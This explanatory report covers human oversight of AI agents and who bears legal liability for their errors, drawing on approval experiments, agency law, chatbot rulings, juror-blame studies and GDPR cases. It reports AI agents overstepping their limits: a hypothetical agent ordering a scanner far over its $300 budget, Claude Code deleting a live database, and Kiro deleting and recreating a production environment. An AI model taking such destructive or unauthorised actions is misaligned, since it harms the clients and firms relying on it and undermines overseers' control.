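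Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped six of the 116 it let through, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The company had a product decision to defend. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own files. The article also gives no figure for how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automated checking is better than constant approval, but pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through.

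Evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People seem to read plans more carefully than prompts. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented. Many of those rejections were probably about how to do the job, not danger, but people who reject plans that often are at least looking at them.

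Developers skip later checks too. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Although 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project.

### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no new data, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more text and more requests than anyone can follow, so people tire and approve without reading, and their skills fade, as Bainbridge described. Developers may also use those approvals to train the next version, which could favour agents whose plans are confident and easy to skim and make careless approval even more likely.

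The experiment with paid testers supports the claim about fatigue. A fall from 17 to 5 per cent within a session is what we would expect from vigilance research, and it happened even with commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

The evidence on skill is less clear. Experienced users interrupt more often than new ones, so they don't seem to become steadily more passive, though people who stay with a product for 750 sessions may differ from those who drop it. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had less to correct or may have noticed fewer problems. Researchers could find out by testing the same people without the agent before and after months of use.

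Neither set of figures tests the claim about training. It remains a reasonable worry about any company that counts approvals as success.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts. The usage data partly support the objection, since users do change their habits with experience. But part of the change is that users stop reviewing individual actions, so they depend more on other ways of noticing trouble.

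The paper's remedies include grouping related actions for review, keeping explicit approval for consequential steps, giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from quick approval, and planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, which is close to what the experiment did. The accountancy firm could drop the prompts for opening folders and keep only those for spending over $300 and for deleting files, with the list of files attached. Anthropic likewise advises governments not to require human approval of every action. Its experiment gives good grounds for that advice, though the company sells agents and would gain from it.

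### Is the firm bound by the scanner order?

Under ordinary agency law, an agent can bind the person they act for, called the principal, to a contract in three main ways. The agent has actual authority if the principal allowed the act. The agent has apparent authority if the principal led the other party to believe that the agent was allowed to act. The principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it after learning about it.

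These rules were written for human agents. American law has generally treated a program as its user's tool, which does not free the user from responsibility. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did, so being in a meeting is not by itself a defence for the manager.

Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* distinguishes a user's authorisation of the merchant, item and price from their agreement to the terms of sale. The manager authorised the agent to spend up to $300 on a scanner, so it had no actual authority to spend $2,900. But the order came from the firm's account and was paid for with the firm's saved card, and the shop didn't know about the limit, so the shop has a good argument that the firm must pay. That argument would be weaker if the agent had sent the limit with the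 order, or if the shop's software had steered the agent to a more expensive model.

The manager's response at eleven also matters. If she cancels at once, the firm can still argue that it never agreed. If she sees the confirmation, says nothing and starts using the scanner when it arrives, the firm has probably ratified the purchase. European consumers can usually cancel an online order within 14 days, but a firm buying office equipment generally has no such right.

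Courts have not yet settled who bears this kind of loss. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* lists it among the open questions in online commerce law. The nearest American appeal ruling concerns purchases that users wanted to make against the shop's wishes. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and the browser then contacts Amazon from the user's computer. Amazon sued under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access and won a temporary order blocking the assistant.

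On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. It held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose users to criminal liability, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court left its decision in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

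The court limited its ruling to computer access and left contract and tort claims open, so a shop would be stretching the case if it used this reasoning to argue that the user has ordered whatever the agent orders. ZwillGen quotes the court's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an agent's acts.

### When the business answers for what its AI tells people

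Businesses also use AI to deal with outsiders, who have no part in supervising it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had promised a customer a bereavement discount. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts.

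*The Bot Gave Away the Store* suggests apparent authority as another basis for such claims. A company that uses a chatbot for customer service under its own brand gives customers reason to rely on the chatbot's answers. Apparent authority would help a customer more than negligence does, because the company could be bound by the chatbot's promise even if it had tested the chatbot carefully.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, the system offered compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the court rejected his claim. According to Sixth Tone, it held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise on its own and that the developer had not authorised this one to speak for the company.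 The ruling is now final, and Gowling WLG describes it as part of a fault-based approach to AI errors in China.

The cases had different outcomes, but they are fairly easy to reconcile because both depended on fault. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a customer's question about the airline's own fares. Liang's was discussing a university that its developer didn't run, and few people would believe that the developer had agreed to pay for every mistake. If the accountancy firm's website had a chatbot that misquoted the firm's fees, the firm would be much closer to Air Canada's position.

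### The deleted tax records

The client whose records disappeared hired the firm and never dealt with the agent. The client can sue the firm for breaking the contract or for failing to take reasonable care of the records. In California, AB 316 would stop the firm from defending itself by saying that the agent had acted autonomously.

The firm's worst mistake was probably giving the agent permission to delete the only copy of something, rather than the manager's hour away from the screen. Suppose the loss is $80,000 and a backup service costs $240 a year. Under the Hand formula, the backup is worth buying if it removes at least a 0.3 per cent annual chance of that loss ($240 ÷ $80,000).

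Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that Claude Code deleted a live system, including years of course data, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the agent unable to tell the live site from duplicates that were safe to remove. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and, by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish, had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

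After paying its client, the accountancy firm might try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but their contract may leave the firm with most of the loss. Standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees, according to an insurance industry report cited in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026). If the firm pays $100 a month, the developer would owe at most $1,200 and the firm would bear the other $78,800. Some courts refuse to enforce such a cap, for example when the developer was grossly negligent or, in Britain, when the term is unreasonable.

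The client didn't sign that contract, so the cap doesn't normally limit the client's own claim against the developer. That claim could still fail, because negligence law often excludes purely financial losses and the EU's new product rules don't cover the destruction of data used for professional purposes.

A developer can also point to its instructions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. In a dispute, this advice could help to show that the user had been warned. But a developer that relied on human approval as its main safeguard would have to explain an experiment in which 86 per cent of people approved a dangerous command.

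### Who caused the Kiro outage?

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working. The *Financial Times* reported the outage in February 2026, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would have. A senior employee described this outage and another, involving a tool called Amazon Q Developer, as "small but entirely foreseeable".

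Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", though it had also told the newspaper, more narrowly, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

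Outside engineers and analysts mostly blamed the controls around the agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to a live system without peer review, "AI or not". James Andersen, an industry analyst, described developers elsewhere who were under pressure to deliver faster and gave AI too much freedom. TechTarget reported that Amazon had neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

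The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An agent can choose a destructive action and carry it out with access an engineer gave it, at a company that required no second check on either. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but neither account shows whether a person would have.

"User error" is still an incomplete explanation. Amazon developed Kiro, deployed it and employed the engineer, so blaming the user drew attention away from a product Amazon sells, much as a moral crumple zone does. Amazon also responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would have been unnecessary if one engineer's settings had been the whole problem.

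A similar dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site. The *Financial Times* reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting in March 2026 listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. According to Fortune (2026), the company said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In that case, the agent's error reached the live system even though it had to go through a person first.

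## Whom do jurors and the public blame?

A company that attributes an accident to its user, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, needs others to accept that explanation. In an American court, they may be jurors who know little about automation. Researchers have tried to predict jurors' reactions by asking members of the public to judge invented accidents. Most of these experiments involve cars, and the results depend heavily on who makes a mistake in the story.

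### When the driver and the car both err

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer that neither the car nor its driver had detected, and the Tesla driver died. Rumours soon spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, although investigators found no evidence of it. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, examines whether this readiness to blame the human is a general tendency.

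The researchers wrote stories about a car with two "drivers" that kills a pedestrian. One driver controls the car and the other monitors it, and either can be a human or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the first driver stays on a course that will hit the pedestrian and the second does nothing, so both make a mistake. In a "bad intervention", the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian, so only the second makes a mistake. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, both on 100-point scales, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

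In the first experiment, 786 American adults gave a machine that failed to avoid the pedestrian a blame score of 68 when a machine did both the driving and the monitoring. When a human was the monitor, the driving machine's score fell to 57, although it had driven in the same way. In a second experiment, with 779 people, the machine scored 76 when the car was fully automated and 60 when a human was supposed to be watching it. In both experiments, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine when both had erred. After a bad intervention, by contrast, participants mostly blamed whichever driver had swerved, with no reliable difference between human and machine.

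The gap shrank in later tests. When Awad and colleagues presented the missed interventions as realistic newspaper articles to 375 people, the human received about 11 points more blame than the machine. The difference was only 2.6 points when they repeated the test with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The human still received more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic groups, so the difference is probably real, but one that small would hardly change how a jury divides damages.

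Awad and colleagues nevertheless warn that juries may be too lenient on manufacturers in such cases and that regulators may have to set safety standards instead. Their historical example is a better argument for regulation than the 2.6 points. Before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people attributed crashes to bad driving. Manufacturers designed cars to protect people in a crash only after regulation made them do so.

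### Blame after a handover

Avery studied crashes that follow a handover, in which the car tells the driver to take control. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service each read 16 stories about such crashes. The stories differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how much time passed between the handover and the crash. After each story, participants rated fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), where 50 meant equal fault.

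The average was 12.5 (margin of error 7 to 18), and even the story least favourable to the AI averaged below 28. Giving participants a different party to blame changed little. The average was again about 12.5 when the top of the scale was labelled with the AI's developers, and 15.4 with the company that had created the AI, with 30 new participants in each version. Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias" because the person who receives the handover gets most of the blame for dropping it.

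In a further version, 35 people each read about one crash and answered questions about fault, blame, cause and legal liability. On all four, they held the driver mostly responsible. They also leaned towards agreeing that the driver's behaviour superseded any negligence by the AI or its makers, averaging 66 on a scale where 50 meant "unsure". Jurors who follow this intuition could excuse a manufacturer that the law would hold liable, because a driver's foreseeable lapse is not usually a superseding cause.

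Thirty people is a small sample, but the average was so far from 50 that chance is an unlikely explanation. The stories are a bigger concern because they introduced the AI as a system that had proven itself in testing and on real roads, which may have made participants look for a human mistake. In some stories, the driver had also been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, so blaming the driver was not obviously a bias.

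The single scale also forced participants to take fault from one party to give it to the other, which people do not always do. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants judged a crash involving a human driver who had an AI assistant. They rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower when the assistant had been active than when it had been off, but they rated the assistant's responsibility 47 points higher. The active assistant therefore increased the total responsibility they assigned.

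### A judge who followed bad advice

People might blame whoever acts last, whether or not a machine is involved. To test this, Avery wrote a story in which a judge sets bail for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery. An adviser rates him a high risk and recommends $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agrees. The man cannot pay and spends a long time in jail, but the charges do not lead to a conviction, and researchers later suspect racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read that the adviser was an AI, and the rest read that it was a human expert with the same record.

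Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), and the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. They held the judge more at fault than the AI, but split the fault almost evenly between the judge and the human expert. If the type of adviser made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 50. The result is much less dramatic than the one for car crashes, perhaps because the AI's contribution to the bail decision was easier to see.

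Avery suggests that people look for someone to blame who is capable of acting morally. Participants rated each party's moral capacity for the task, giving the judge 63 out of 100, the human expert 50 and the AI 18. Parties with higher scores also tended to receive more fault. Elish's proposal that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation may not explain these judgments, because members of the public have no obvious reason to protect a bail program.

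An older experiment by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser shows how moral judgements can affect judgements about cause. In their story, a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. The department allows assistants to take pens but expects professors to buy their own. Participants said the professor had caused the shortage and the assistant had not. If people think a machine cannot do anything morally wrong, they may see the driver as the cause of a crash even when the machine contributed just as much.

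### Drivers with little chance to react

Participants might blame drivers because they overestimate what a driver can do. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested this by asking about the driver's abilities as well as about blame. As Young (2022) describes the experiment in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, each of 250 people read one of five stories in which the automation failed without warning and the driver had to take over at once. The driver was paying attention in one story and distracted in the other four, for example by reading the news on a display or thinking about dinner.

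Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less aware of the failure and less able to take control, but still blamed them more than the attentive driver. Many explained that the driver should have expected the automation to fail, had chosen to use this kind of car or had neglected to supervise it. Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's reduced ability to respond should instead reduce the blame and shift responsibility to the manufacturer, because automation predictably makes people less vigilant. They use the term "culpability gap" for the difference between the blame people assign and the blame a driver deserves.

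The participants' view is easier to defend for the driver who chose to read the news than for the one whose mind wandered, but they blamed both about equally. The experiment had only about 50 people per story, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, it gives no sign that the public makes the allowance for fading attention that vigilance research would support.

### When only one of them errs

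Other researchers have found that people are harsher on machines. Peng Liu and a colleague, Du, ran experiments about semi-automated car crashes caused by either the human or the automation. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than they blamed a human who caused an equivalent crash. Participants also considered the automation's crash less acceptable and thought its victim should receive more compensation.

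The same tendency appears when nobody is supervising. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read six stories about a driver's mistake, and those who read about a machine driver blamed it more than the others blamed a human driver. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 British people six incidents in which the vehicle was only partly responsible. Participants blamed an autonomous vehicle more than a human driver in five of them, but blamed the human more in the sixth, which involved a bus. A follow-up experiment found that this was because participants expected a human driver to see that accident coming.

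These findings conflict with those of Awad and colleagues less than they appear to. People judged machines more harshly in stories where only one party erred, and were lenient towards them when both erred and a human was there to prevent the harm. People may expect a machine to drive better than a person, and so judge it severely when it errs alone. When a supervisor has also failed, that person's lapse may draw some of their attention away from the machine.

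That does not explain everything. When only one driver erred in the stories by Awad and colleagues, participants treated humans and machines about the same, whereas Liu's participants were harder on the machine. Zhang and colleagues point to the wording of Liu's stories, which attributed the automation's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness". Participants may have taken the malfunction as a sign of a defective product and excused the inattentiveness because everyone is inattentive sometimes. But inattentiveness could equally sound like the worse failing, so the wording is only a possible explanation.

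Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no general preference for blaming the human or the machine. Their three studies, with 628 people in total, covered driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had violated a norm, and they blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Neither supervised the other, which may be why the human received no extra blame.

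The idea that people blame whoever broke a rule fits most of the other results too. Drivers have an explicit duty to watch the road, so when a driver fails to intervene, participants can easily name what the driver did wrong. The idea fits less well with the finding that participants blamed a machine less when a human was monitoring it, even though the machine made the same driving mistake.

A missed error always begins with a mistake by the machine, so whom people blame may depend on whether they think the supervisor also failed. If the hospital's nurse had clicked past the dangerous potassium result, jurors might well blame mainly the nurse. If the result was never among the 200, the nurse broke no rule, and the case would look more like one where only the machine erred. Jurors might then blame the software company or the hospital. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments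 tested a supervisor who sampled cases and never saw the harmful one.

### Radiologists who overrule a correct alert

In radiology, researchers have asked people to decide something closer to a real legal question. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave 1,334 adults one of two malpractice cases in 2025. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and participants had to say whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some read that no AI was involved. The rest read that an AI program had also missed the abnormality or had correctly flagged it, and some of these also learned how often the program was wrong. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

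| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist was not reliably protected when the AI made the same mistake, but fared considerably worse after overruling a correct alert. In the brain bleed case, overruling the alert raised the share siding with the patient by almost 17 percentage points compared with having no AI.

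Some of this blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning has had an extra chance to find the bleed. But the value of the warning depends on how often the program is right, and participants seem to have assumed that it was right most of the time. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as "magic". When participants learned that half of the program's alerts were false, they no longer judged radiologists more harshly for overruling it in the brain bleed case.

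The other error rate may have helped radiologists for a different reason. If only one in 100 of the program's all-clears is wrong, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see, so a careful radiologist could have missed it too.

Error rates had less effect in the cancer case, where they reduced support for the patient by six or seven points. Each group had only about 136 people, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

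### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether jurors judge radiologists differently if they read a scan before seeing the AI's result. In the experiment, published in March 2026, a 50-year-old arrives at hospital with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Another doctor gives the patient a drug that worsens the bleeding, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. Half of the 282 participants were told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others were told that the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it, reaching the same conclusion both times.

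In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when the radiologist read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3 per cent who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI, so reading the scan twice seemed to remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

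The experiment cannot show which part of the procedure mattered, because the second group's radiologist both looked at the scan more often and formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. If people were impressed by the independent opinion, a hospital might get the same benefit by having radiologists quickly record a first impression before seeing the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that it is unknown whether two readings would help when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

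In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein leaves it to each practice to weigh the extra time two readings take against the legal risk. Baird explains in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists who fear being sued have a reason not to contradict the AI, even when they think it is wrong. Patients then go through unnecessary scans and tests. This incentive works against any organisation that hopes its staff will catch the AI's false alarms.

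### When the advice concerns treatment

Doctors who reject advice about treatment face a similar penalty. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults, who read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

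Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored highest, at 5.8. Those who rejected that advice, and so departed from both the AI's recommendation and normal practice, scored lowest, at 3.9. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.1 and those who kept to the standard dose scored 4.6. Following normal practice therefore did not protect doctors who had overruled the AI, although legal scholars had expected it to.

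Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and found the same order of scores but smaller differences. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 0.7 points, compared with 1.9 in the original. The difference may be due to a change in public attitudes to AI or to the studies' use of different survey companies.

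The study also surveyed 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. In Germany, judges decide malpractice cases with help from independent, court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions matter more there than laypeople's. The German doctors also rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (6.0 versus 5.3). Medical training does not seem to remove the preference for accepting the machine's advice, and replacing a jury with experts might not remove it either.

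Even the doctors who rejected standard advice scored above the midpoint of 4 in all three newer samples. Most people did not find any of the decisions plainly unreasonable. The experiments show which choice is safer for the doctor after something goes wrong, but they do not show that a jury would find either doctor negligent.

### Telling jurors about the machine's limits

If jurors misjudge supervisors because they know little about automation, informing them might help. Avery gave the bail story to another 80 people and told half of them about research showing that handovers put the person who takes over at a disadvantage. The people who weren't told gave an average rating of 38.3, again towards the judge, while those who were told averaged 49.4, almost an even split between the judge and the AI.

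The text stated that handovers set people up for failure, which is more one-sided than anything a judge is likely to tell a jury. In a trial, this information would more often come from an expert witness, and the other side could call its own expert to disagree. Answers also varied more among the informed participants. Avery suggests that some may have blamed the judge more after learning that people perform badly in this role, perhaps because they expected a judge to know this and take extra care.

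The radiology experiments tested the effect of disclosing a program's error rate, which is more realistic information because a lawyer could present it as evidence. Disclosing the rate made a large difference in the brain bleed case, but its effect in the cancer case was uncertain. A supervisor can use an error rate only if someone has measured it, and the developer or the hospital may be the only party that can.

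Information may also affect defendants differently. In the bail story, it shifted blame from the judge to the AI. In the radiology cases, only the radiologist was on trial, so participants who became more sympathetic to the radiologist sided with the defence against the patient. Nobody asked them whether the hospital or the software company should pay instead.

### From invented cases to real verdicts

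Researchers use invented cases partly because there are few real ones to study. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and those that reach trial can take years, according to Penn State. Invented cases also let researchers change one detail at a time, so they are good evidence that a detail such as a second reading can affect people's judgement, but much weaker evidence of how often a real jury would reach a particular verdict.

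Awad and colleagues argue that their participants' answers may carry over reasonably well to real crashes. Research has found that people often act differently in real moral situations than they say they would in imagined ones, but this is mainly a problem for predicting their own conduct, not their judgements of others. Still, a participant who reads a few paragraphs has not seen the victim's family, heard a driver cross-examined or read a company's internal emails. A trial can supply evidence of a manufacturer's choices that a short description leaves out, and that evidence could shift blame away from the driver.

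Jurors also decide together, and none of these experiments tested group decisions. Avery cites research on group polarisation, in which discussion pushes people towards a more extreme version of the view they already hold, and expects it could strengthen fumble bias. Other research suggests that discussion helps jurors correct individual misunderstandings.

The jury system could magnify a difference between individuals. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from the people in the double-reading experiment, about 94 per cent of juries would start with a majority for the patient after a single reading, compared with about 47 per cent after two. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel concluded in *The American Jury* (1966), a classic study of criminal trials, that the first ballot nearly always decides the verdict. If that also holds for malpractice trials, a second reading would affect the outcome more than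 the individual answers suggest.

The closest real test so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. That agrees with the finding that people blame the human more when both have erred, but Tesla's share is larger than the handover experiments would suggest. If the 15.4 in Avery's company version were a percentage of fault, it would be less than half of Tesla's share. An important difference from the experiments is that Autopilot never asked the driver to take over.

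Avery expected that technology companies might have the advantage in the first wave of these trials. Two Californian juries found for Tesla in 2023, although the driver in one of those cases had been drinking. But the Florida jury awarded $243 million against the company, mostly in punitive damages. An experiment that measures only how people assign fault cannot predict an award like that. Liu's finding that people want more compensation for victims of automation comes closest to predicting it, and it suggests that a company could persuade jurors that someone else was more to blame and still owe large damages.

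## Does human oversight lower an organisation's legal risk?

Human supervision can change an organisation's legal position well before an accident reaches court. Some laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so adding a person may take a decision outside them. Other laws require oversight, so providing it avoids a penalty. If someone sues, having a supervisor may help to show that the organisation took care, or the supervisor may take some of the blame. Insurers and business partners might also offer better terms. Each benefit has its own conditions, and a supervisor who checks only some of the time does not meet all of them.

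### Decisions a machine makes alone

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

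Suppose a lender's program refuses 1,000 applications a month and a loan officer rereads a random 50. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so rereading those 50 doesn't change how it applies to the other 950. At ten minutes each, rereading all 1,000 would take 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job.

The lender could instead rely on an exception in Article 22 and have the officer review only the refusals that applicants contest. If 60 applicants contested, the reviews would take ten hours. These occasional reviews would not take the decisions outside Article 22, but they would provide a safeguard the lender needs to automate the decisions lawfully. The lender would still have to show that the exception applied, and saving money on staff does not make automation necessary for a contract.

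Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to lower an organisation's legal risk either. A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about the data, it gave her score but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the lending decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

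The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank generally could not explain it. The ruling does not specify how closely a bank must follow a score for the score to count as a decision. If loan officers refused 98 of every 100 people with low scores, the score would in effect decide the outcome, but this would be much less clear if they refused 60.

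### Why two reviewers did not protect Uber

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, it deactivated a driver's account only after two members of its risk team agreed. A lower Dutch court accepted this as human involvement, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers who had sued.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced those three decisions. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or given them a chance to respond. The fourth driver had been interviewed before losing access, which convinced the court that a person had probably been involved in that decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after an initial block before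 deciding what to do.

The court's approach matches official European guidance, which requires human review to be more than a "token gesture". As Crootof and colleagues describe it, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Some scholars had read the word "solely" in Article 22 more literally, so that even nominal human involvement would be enough. Baum and Laux also think that the article's wording only requires a person to be present. The Amsterdam ruling shows that organisations would be unwise to rely on that reading.

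ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that a court later penalised Uber for not giving two of the drivers the explanation the appeal judges had ordered.

In a separate case in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of almost €825 million. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low ratings. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022.

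Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. At an hour each, one employee could have reviewed those deactivations in about three weeks, although reviewing the temporary suspensions as well would have taken longer.

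### California's three conditions

California has written its own test of meaningful review into rules on automated decision-making technology. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, announced the rules' final approval in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the rules.

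The rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human judgement in a significant decision. These include decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. Businesses must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain on request how they used it and usually let people opt out.

A business avoids these duties if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists three conditions: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If the reviewer fails any of them, the decision counts as made without human involvement, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. Earlier drafts of the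 rules also covered technology that substantially helped a person to decide, so the final version gives businesses a stronger reason to add a reviewer.

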